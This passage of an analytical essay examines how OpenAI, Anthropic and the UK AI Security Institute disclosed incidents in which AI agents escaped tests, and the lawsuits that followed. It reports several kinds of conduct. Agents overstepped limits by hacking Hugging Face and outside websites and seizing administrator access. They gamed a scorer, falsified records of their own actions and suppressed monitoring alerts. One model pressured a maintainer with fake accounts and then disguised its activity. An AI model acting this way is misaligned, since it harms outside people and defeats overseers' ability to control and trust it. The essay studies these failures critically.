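OpenAI had written on 21 July that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixated on finding a solution to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks appear to be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without doing the tasks, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it.

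OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have submitted the proof and passed.

In its technical report, OpenAI still presented the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. In its summary, it gave both that explanation and another, that the agents were trying to hide earlier cheating from the automated scorer. Both can be true, since hundreds of agents need not all have had the same aim, but they point to different dangers. Stealing an answer is ordinary cheating, while hiding it is an attempt to avoid detection, although the investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

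#### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

In the days after the Hugging Face attack, between 13 and 19 July, other agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Their activity set off the 19 July alert, which led OpenAI to discover the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the access to its cluster did not affect customers' data. The access became public at Black Hat, and the August documents added the details.

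One of the models involved on 19 July was a different research model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra. On 28 July OpenAI had written that no models planned for upcoming release "were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". That was true, and OpenAI did not plan to release this model either. But a reader reassured by the statement about OpenAI's next product would have wanted to know about this closely related model.

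### What OpenAI knew when it published its first post

Readers can tell from the August documents which of the missing facts OpenAI had not yet discovered on 21 July and which it knew but left out.

| Fact missing from the post of 21 July | Did OpenAI know it then? | Where it disclosed the fact |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July | Yes | In outline at Black Hat, with dates on 26 August |
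| Agents had used a hidden message board | Almost certainly. Staff shut down 311 storage areas used for it on 20 July | Black Hat |
| Agents had gained administrator control over some of OpenAI's own systems. The post said only that they had moved through its research environment to reach the internet | Yes, though perhaps not the full extent. On 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Black Hat |
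| Staff had seen warning signs in May and June | Some staff did. The people who wrote the post may not have | Reports of 26 August |
| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | Very unlikely | Report by Wijk and colleagues |
| The main motive was to learn how the scorer worked | Probably not | Report by Wijk and colleagues |

The last two facts took weeks to establish. OpenAI had saved a copy of the message board on 20 July, so it had much of the evidence when it wrote the post, but nobody could have read tens of thousands of cryptic messages in a day. OpenAI was wrong to write "all evidence" when it had examined so little of it.

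The first three are harder to excuse. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment". Its post described one failure of that isolation but left out that agents had already taken over part of the same environment in late June, and that OpenAI had repaired it and resumed testing the day before the agents escaped again. Prior failures of this kind are material because, once readers know about them, the escape looks like a problem that the company had seen and underestimated rather than an unforeseeable accident.

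OpenAI said it released the story in stages because its investigation was unfinished, and that it published early to help other companies defend themselves. An unfinished investigation is a good reason to withhold conclusions, and waiting for a complete account would have left the public without any explanation from OpenAI until late August. But the unfinished investigation doesn't explain why OpenAI left out events that its staff had dealt with the day before.

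Security was another reason to hold back some details, since describing the weaknesses too early could have helped criminals. On 21 July the maker of the vulnerable software was still working on a fix, and OpenAI was rebuilding its compromised systems. OpenAI named the software a week later, and Forlini reported that the maker had fixed the flaw by then. But criminals could have done little with the news that agents had shared a message board since May, or that OpenAI had been slow to notice the attack.

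### How far the outside investigation could check OpenAI's account

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called in late July for independent researchers to investigate such serious incidents, or at least to review the companies' own investigations. METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, who had posted the list of 13 points the week before. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

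OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. In Redwood's summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, as do news reports. The full report gives it as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators saw were from 7 July or later. They answered seven agreed questions about the agents' instructions, reasoning and behaviour. The following subjects were outside their remit:

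- the events of May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach had spread
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat

The investigators therefore could not check how OpenAI had handled the warning signs, which is the part of the story that reflects worst on the company. The public has only OpenAI's account of that part. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, so their work does not verify it.

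#### Access to the records

Within those limits, their access was good and improved over time. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, including the agents' private reasoning.

The return visits mattered because the first batches of transcripts were badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and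 concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI responded with nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. They drew another 100 messages and matched 99 to an agent. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their report would have rested on less than a third of the evidence. They would also have missed one of their most striking findings, made only on the third visit, that some agents had learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contained these falsifications, though all those the investigators noticed were small tests.

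#### Redactions

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators stated on the first page that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is more useful than silence about redactions, because readers know that three named people have seen the removed material and judged it unimportant, though readers still have to trust that judgement. OpenAI also limited the investigators to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase many other passages.

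The investigators wrote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A regulator with legal powers would not have to make that trade-off. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the discussion forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access that US air crash investigators have. The objection is fair about the scope, but less so about the transcripts, since OpenAI kept providing more of them.

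#### What the investigators could not establish

Three investigators could not read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the attackers' point of view. One agent described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

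In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) took the investigation as evidence that people can't use AI to counter rogue AI. The investigators' view was more mixed. They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they themselves could not have done the work in six days without AI.

They also could not say why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether the agents would otherwise have achieved their aim. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages on the board, but could not rule it out, because agents had administrator access to the system by 19 July and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July.

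### What was still missing after August

In her third article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's technical report did not include the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The report also contained no code and none of the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. OpenAI did not answer her question about the prompt.

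She was right about the technical report, but OpenAI quoted several messages in the summary it published the same day. Wijk and colleagues also described the instructions in general terms. Agents were to use one specified weakness in the target software and would fail if they used any other method. The exact wording would still help, because a prompt that pushed agents to succeed no matter what would shift more of the blame to the people who wrote it.

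Schulman never got the full transcript he had asked for, but the reports answered his questions. Separate agents had found one another, and some had begun giving out work. There had been no single agent in charge whose subordinates drifted away from its goals. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then justified it by reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

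In September, outside researchers found signs of other activity that OpenAI had not described. A group called the Nightingale collective had already traced agents' messages to an obscure German wiki. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had since found similar traces elsewhere. On a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks. Agents also used other people's access keys to collect public crime statistics from an FBI website.

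The researchers believe these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to use the web. The link to OpenAI rests on the researchers' analysis, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nolan. But several OpenAI staff had told Wijk and colleagues about similar behaviour in the models behind the attack, which had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

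Leaving these websites out of a report about Hugging Face would be an omission at most. The sites' owners had more right to be told than the public did, and OpenAI had promised in July to notify the owners of affected services directly. If OpenAI knew its agents had used the teacher's wiki and did not tell the teacher, that would be closer to concealment. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI knew before the researchers found the edits.

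## Anthropic's reports on its own models' incidents

Two days after OpenAI's first post on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar break-ins. By the next day it had found three. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, a week after the search began.

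Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Another company, Irregular, built the test environments, and the two companies misunderstood each other about the set-up. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

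This first notice was more informative than OpenAI's. It gave the number of runs, described each break-in and listed the dates when Anthropic discovered them and told the victims. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, so it could probably have kept those quiet. But the earliest break-in dated from April, and Anthropic said it had started looking only because of OpenAI's announcement.

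### How the July account changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is whether a model reliably acts as intended. Anthropic said the models had mostly believed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, revised the July account further.

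| Subject | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four. The new one dated from January |
| Main cause | A faulty set-up, which led the models to think their targets were simulated | Also the models' recklessness and their biased reading of evidence that the targets were real |
| The newest model, which stopped once it realised its target was real | A reason for "cautious optimism" | Possibly luck, because the model carried on in most replays |
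| The attack by Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had called the most serious | The model took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data | The model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

Anthropic wrote in September that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude said it believed. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it wrote that "all evidence" pointed to one motive. Both companies explained their models' behaviour before studying it properly, and their first explanations were milder than the later ones.

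Anthropic did not yet know about the fourth incident in July, so its absence then was not an omission. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate OpenAI's agents. In a risk report that spring, Anthropic had written that its Mythos Preview model "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date". By then, the record of the January break-in had been in its files, unnoticed, for months. A company that hasn't read its own logs can therefore be sincere but wrong about its safety record.

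The omission of the deleted records is harder to explain. Anthropic had identified the Opus 4.7 transcripts by 24 July, six days before its first post. That post described what the model took but didn't mention that it had deleted records, so a reader would have assumed the break-in left the data intact. Anthropic's staff may not have noticed the deletions by then, or they may have noticed and left them out. Anthropic hasn't published anything that shows which explanation is right.

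After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, which found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". That wording doesn't rule out less serious cases.

### Two accounts of the UK test

Meanwhile, on 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations for up to three days, and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August.

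In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve data hidden in a simulated network. When permitted methods failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It then used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and the model was still trying when it used up its computing allowance.

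AISI therefore disclosed the incident first. Anthropic commented the same day that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic published its detailed account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, eleven weeks after AISI's report. AISI released its own study of the model's behaviour that same day, with a summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

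| Subject | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | August: its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". October: "no real-world harm was caused" | The model's actions "impacted real people and organizations" |
| Responsibility | AISI's own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had left internet access on, switched off safety filters and had no monitoring built for the test | The model showed "a severe form of dishonesty", but AISI's faulty instructions had made the task nearly impossible |
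| Found only in this account | Two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and tests of other companies' models | A comparison with Anthropic's earlier incidents, and a check of whether its commercial safeguards would have caught the behaviour |
| Still unknown | How far the model understood that it was acting against real people, and whether newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests | How closely its replays matched the original test, because a Claude model simulated some of the tools' responses |

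The two descriptions of harm are compatible, because having to deal with an attack affected the maintainer even if no system was damaged. But AISI (2026) was more definite in October, when it said there was no harm, than in August, when it said it had found none.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models and said that the "overwhelming majority" of runs had gone as intended. That is true overall, but nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, a rate of about 21%. The other was a run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic used the figure of 9 in 43 in its own account, although it reflects worse on its model than the overall figure does.

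The faulty instructions only partly explain the agent's misbehaviour. They mistakenly prohibited the intended way of getting the hidden data, and models may be more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. But AISI reported that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

#### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic reran the worst transcript many times without internet access. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from an early point, the model began the attack in 83% of replays. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed, the figure fell to 13%.

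For AISI's study *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its notes on its earlier work. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, it attacked every time. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

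The most likely explanation is that a warning works before the model commits to an attack but does little afterwards. Anthropic's later restarts agree with AISI's result. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when AISI asked them directly, that doing so would harm real people. The problem is therefore not confined to Anthropic's models, although Mythos 5 was the model that most often gave invalid reasons for thinking its target was simulated.

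Anthropic and AISI differ over why newer Claude models attacked less. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out. Anthropic found that newer models began the attack in 0 to 13% of replays, but the rate could be higher in deployment if the models behave well only when they suspect a test.

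Each organisation called the other's analysis independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues say the two teams worked closely and discussed their findings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. AISI was also investigating a failure of its own and declined to be interviewed about the incident, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI has agreed to share the transcripts with METR for outside review.

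### Whether Anthropic's general safety posts mention the incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) is the closest equivalent to OpenAI's April post on violence, because it describes the company's safeguards in general. It opens with the three July incidents and the UK test, so readers know what the new safeguards are a response to.

In the post, Anthropic also admitted to failures that outsiders were unlikely to discover. A spring review had found problems in more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the company's monitoring had missed, above all, tests run by outside companies.

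The post still reported only three incidents in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had found the overlooked transcripts by the end of August, but it has not said when it identified the fourth break-in among them. If it already knew about the break-in when it published the post, it left out a known incident, though it disclosed it only nine days later. It may have wanted to tell the victim first.

The September post has a less obvious gap. Anthropic wrote in the introduction that, in the four incidents, Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". But AISI had reported five weeks earlier that Mythos 5, when challenged in public, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's sentence was accurate, because the same introduction stated that the post did not cover the UK test. It would still have misled a reader who took it to describe Claude's behaviour in general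 and did not know that the excluded case contradicted it.

An outside review can reveal little about omissions if the company supplies all the material. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They could test the report's reasoning, but they had no independent way to find incidents it left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, though they say it made no redactions.

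### The false tip and the vote counts

In October the public learned that a Claude model, during a test, had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip arrived on 18 July, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), and does not seem to have diverted police resources. Anthropic took more than two months to notice. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and published an account two days later.

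The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the complaint is mainly about Anthropic's monitoring. The complaint is still serious, because detectives cannot discount a false tip if nobody tells them it came from a machine.

Axios also reported that Claude bypassed a paywall on a Georgia government service, without being asked, to collect vote counts during an internal statistics project. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic confirmed this and said the model had not reached voter registration systems or individual voters' records.

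### What a comparison with OpenAI can show

OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, whereas Anthropic took about a week to report its first three incidents. Anthropic's first post was fuller than OpenAI's, but both companies later had to add incidents or events and revise their explanations.

Comparing what the two companies knew beforehand is much harder, because neither company's full internal record is public. OpenAI has disclosed that some of its staff saw warning signs in May and June. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until the July review. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI missed more chances to prevent an attack. But a company that had found similar warnings and not disclosed them would look better than OpenAI does.

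METR may be able to check more of Anthropic's account than the outside investigators could check of OpenAI's. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. OpenAI's investigators had less time and a narrower scope.

The number of incidents each company reports also doesn't show which company is safer. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it went back for records it had missed, and a company that searched less would have reported fewer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists recent incidents, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's own posts for theirs but a news report for one involving Meta. Ranking companies by the incidents they admit would penalise OpenAI and Anthropic, which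 published the most.

The UK test avoids some of this problem because the same outside organization ran both companies' models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The difference is large, but it comes from small samples in a single exercise and may already be out of date. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while Anthropic's newer models did so less often than Mythos 5.

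## Florida's and California's lawsuits over OpenAI's safety claims

Florida and California have asked courts to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, which a company's own incident reports can't settle. Florida sued in June 2026 over what OpenAI told people about ChatGPT, and California sued in November over what it told them about its testing.

US law seldom punishes a company just for failing to mention something, which is a difficulty for both states. A regulator usually has to tie the missing fact to something the company said, sold or did.

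### The consumer law test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Many rulings had interpreted those words by October 1983, when the FTC (1983) summarised its approach in a letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception*. The test can be set out in four steps, shown here with OpenAI's April 2026 post on violence:

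1. **What did the company convey?** The analysis starts with the claims an advertisement makes, as the FTC explains in its guidance on food advertising. These include implied claims. OpenAI wrote that a ban may include steps to detect and stop new accounts, which implies that the steps generally work.
2. **What did it leave out?** An omission counts if readers needed the missing fact to avoid being misled. OpenAI left out that its system had missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.
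3. **How would a reasonable consumer understand it?** If the company is addressing a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would take the message. A parent reading about safeguards would probably not guess that one had recently failed.
4. **Is the fact material?** It is if it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about the product, as the FTC (2016) put it in a later restatement.

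The FTC considers the overall impression a document gives, looking at the entire text and how its phrases read next to one another, according to a passage of the policy statement reprinted by ANA, a US advertisers' association. If the document alone doesn't make clear what it implies, the agency looks for outside evidence of how reasonable consumers read it.

The FTC has to show that a statement is likely to mislead people, but it doesn't have to find anyone who was misled. It also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, which helps when a regulator can see that an incident is missing from a post but not who took it out.

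### Why silence is safer in securities law

Investors have a harder time suing over omissions. In *Macquarie v. Moab*, shareholders complained that a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. They argued that another securities rule required it to disclose the risk.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, even if the company had a separate duty to disclose the fact. The rule bans untrue statements and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading, so investors have to identify the statement that the omission made misleading.

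Consumer law gives a regulator more grounds for a case because it covers practices as well as statements. The FTC treats the sale of a product as an implied promise that it is fit for its purpose, so a company that sells a chatbot makes that promise even if it publishes nothing about safety. Regulators can also call a practice unfair without proving that it deceived anyone, as Florida and California have both done.

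### Florida's case about ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accused the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the 83-page complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's text on parental controls, and that the state's first numbered allegation reads, in full, "Not so."

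The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims. Its deception claim uses a definition from the Florida courts that closely follows the FTC's. Under that definition, deception is a "representation, omission, or practice" likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Florida objects to three main kinds of statement.

OpenAI advertised on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida says the company does not verify users' ages and alerts parents only in "limited situations", and only if they have linked their account to their child's. This is the state's most promising example, because a protection that a parent has to set up is not a default. OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to how ChatGPT answers teenagers, and that "helps" is not a guarantee.

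OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission", but Florida alleges that the company cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to a week so that it could launch a day before a rival Google model. The state also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. Florida says the advertisements don't disclose that the chatbot makes mistakes and invents information.

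The state also says OpenAI withheld several dangers to children, including that ChatGPT might promote self-harm, encourage violence, cause addiction or weaken their thinking.

#### Did OpenAI hide these risks?

Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show that the company knew of the danger. In it, OpenAI warned that the model might produce harmful content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". This is good evidence that OpenAI knew, but the warning was public, so it also undercuts the accusation of concealment.

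A technical report on an earlier model does less to weaken the claim that the advertising misled people. A parent who sees a LinkedIn advertisement is unlikely to have read the report, and the consumer law test is what the advertisement conveyed to that parent.

Florida also did not use a better documented omission. Its complaint gives the Tumbler Ridge shooting one sentence, which puts the number killed at nine, apparently counting the shooter. The complaint does not mention that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account and decided not to call the police, and it does not cite the April post, published five weeks before the complaint. OpenAI had admitted the facts missing from that post, but it can contest much of what Florida alleges about GPT-4o. Florida may have preferred to focus on harm to its own residents.

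#### Where the case stands

OpenAI first moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court, arguing that the complaint raised a question of federal law because it cites a federal children's privacy statute, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied that it was suing only under state law. The federal court found that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, Mealey's reported on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

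On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, while the case continues, bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The request also relied on events after the original complaint. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reported that it cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked other companies' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge.

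The injunction would do much more than correct what OpenAI says. In the June complaint, Florida also asked for a narrower permanent order barring the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. That order fits the deception claim much better, since a company can fix a misleading advertisement by rewriting it.

In response to several states' lawsuits over ChatGPT, OpenAI has said that it built protections for children into the chatbot and will keep improving it. It may also make the arguments it has used in private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. In those cases, it contends that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the Florida court agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, the state would lose its two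 product liability claims, but it could still argue that OpenAI's advertising was deceptive, because the consumer law also covers services.

### California's case about OpenAI's tests

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. In it, he says OpenAI "misled and endangered" the public.

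| What California says OpenAI told the public | What California sets against it |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing outsiders' resources |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only days after the attack |
| It tested models in secure environments that could contain them | Agents broke out, attacked Hugging Face and gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems |
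| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately leaves out or removes protections while training and experimenting with models |

The right-hand column is the stronger half of the case because OpenAI's own August reports describe the earlier warning signs, the late discovery and the takeover of internal systems, which makes those facts hard to deny. California simplifies one of them when it says OpenAI became aware of its loss of control after Hugging Face "informed" it of the attack. By OpenAI's account, its own staff found the link and contacted Hugging Face. But that was days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, so the difference does little to support the claim of robust monitoring.

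The left-hand column needs more support because California's introduction paraphrases OpenAI's assurances. The exact wording will matter, since the July attack would disprove a promise to monitor every test constantly but not a promise to monitor tests. The dates of the assurances matter too, because OpenAI can't have misled anyone in 2025 by leaving out an attack that happened in 2026.

California also relies on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's public plan for handling severe risks from its models. The complaint says OpenAI did not put in place the continuous monitoring that the framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A breach of a specific written commitment is easier to prove than a failure to be "safe", though OpenAI may dispute what the framework required for unreleased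 research models.

The state also cites later disclosures. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that OpenAI said in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This shows that the weakness in monitoring went beyond a single test, but it can show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were knowingly false only if the company already knew about the problem when it gave them.

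#### Two legal routes

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of the three is enough. The misleading assurances fit "fraudulent". Testing dangerous models in a poorly contained environment could be "unfair" even if nobody had read OpenAI's statements about it.

The other route is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Familiar examples are blocked roads and polluted air. California argues that agents able to escape and attack other computers endanger everyone who relies on the internet. It wants the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

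The size of the penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe a combined $400,000 if it counted 80 escapes, or $5 billion if it counted a million people who had received a misleading assurance.

### More than 80 incidents, but 27 disclosed

California alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Headwaters Wire noted that the state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80".

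*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Neither Headwaters Wire nor Boone mentions that number in their accounts of the lawsuit, so it has less support than the figure of 80.

If all 27 are among the 80, OpenAI had published about a third of its loss-of-control incidents and left out at least 53. That conclusion depends on both numbers counting the same thing, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

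- **The unit.** The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, or as several if OpenAI counted each outside service that the agents used. California gives no definition of losing control beside its figure of 80, and Xinhua does not say how anyone arrived at 27.
- **The setting.** The 80 happened "during testing". OpenAI has also disclosed misbehaviour by agents that its staff were using for ordinary work. If the 27 include any of those, the two lists only partly overlap, and more than 53 testing incidents are missing from the public record.
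- **The date.** OpenAI kept searching its records after July. Some incidents may have reached the state before the company had finished investigating them, and it may have intended to publish them later.
- **Who was told.** The state says OpenAI gave it redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that describe security incidents. Some of these may be notices to organisations that the agents had affected. An incident that OpenAI reported to its victim is missing from the public record, but the company did not conceal it from the victim.

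The 80 incidents could also range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one stealing passwords. Many may not have been serious enough for California's SB 53 to require developers to report them. Anthropic said how many test runs it had searched, but California does not say how many tests produced OpenAI's 80 incidents, so readers can't calculate a rate.

The numbers suggest that OpenAI knew of many more cases than it had published, which is material, but they don't support a claim that it hid two thirds of its failures. Someone who had read OpenAI's August account would have known about one serious attack, the warnings before it and the intrusion into the company's own systems, but probably would not have guessed that there were dozens of other cases.

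OpenAI could resolve most of this by publishing a list with the date of each incident, what the agent did, when staff noticed and whom they told. California says the company refused to give investigators detailed information about "the full universe of incidents". Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before suing, and says OpenAI answered it largely with blog posts and other public material. OpenAI did give the state the count of 80, but without a list, even the regulator cannot tell minor escapes from serious ones.

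### OpenAI's answer to California

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and address misaligned behaviour, citing its technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

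OpenAI has published a good deal, and it allowed an unflattering outside investigation. But "transparent" implies complete disclosure, and the investigators could not examine how staff had handled the earlier warnings. If California's figures are even roughly comparable, the word is also misleading about how many incidents the public knows about. Boone's article does not quote Pusateri on the 80.

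He is right that other companies have this problem too: Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. This might help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, if it can show that its precautions were as good as other developers'. It doesn't help against the deception claim, because other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's description of its own tests accurate.

### Where the two cases could fail

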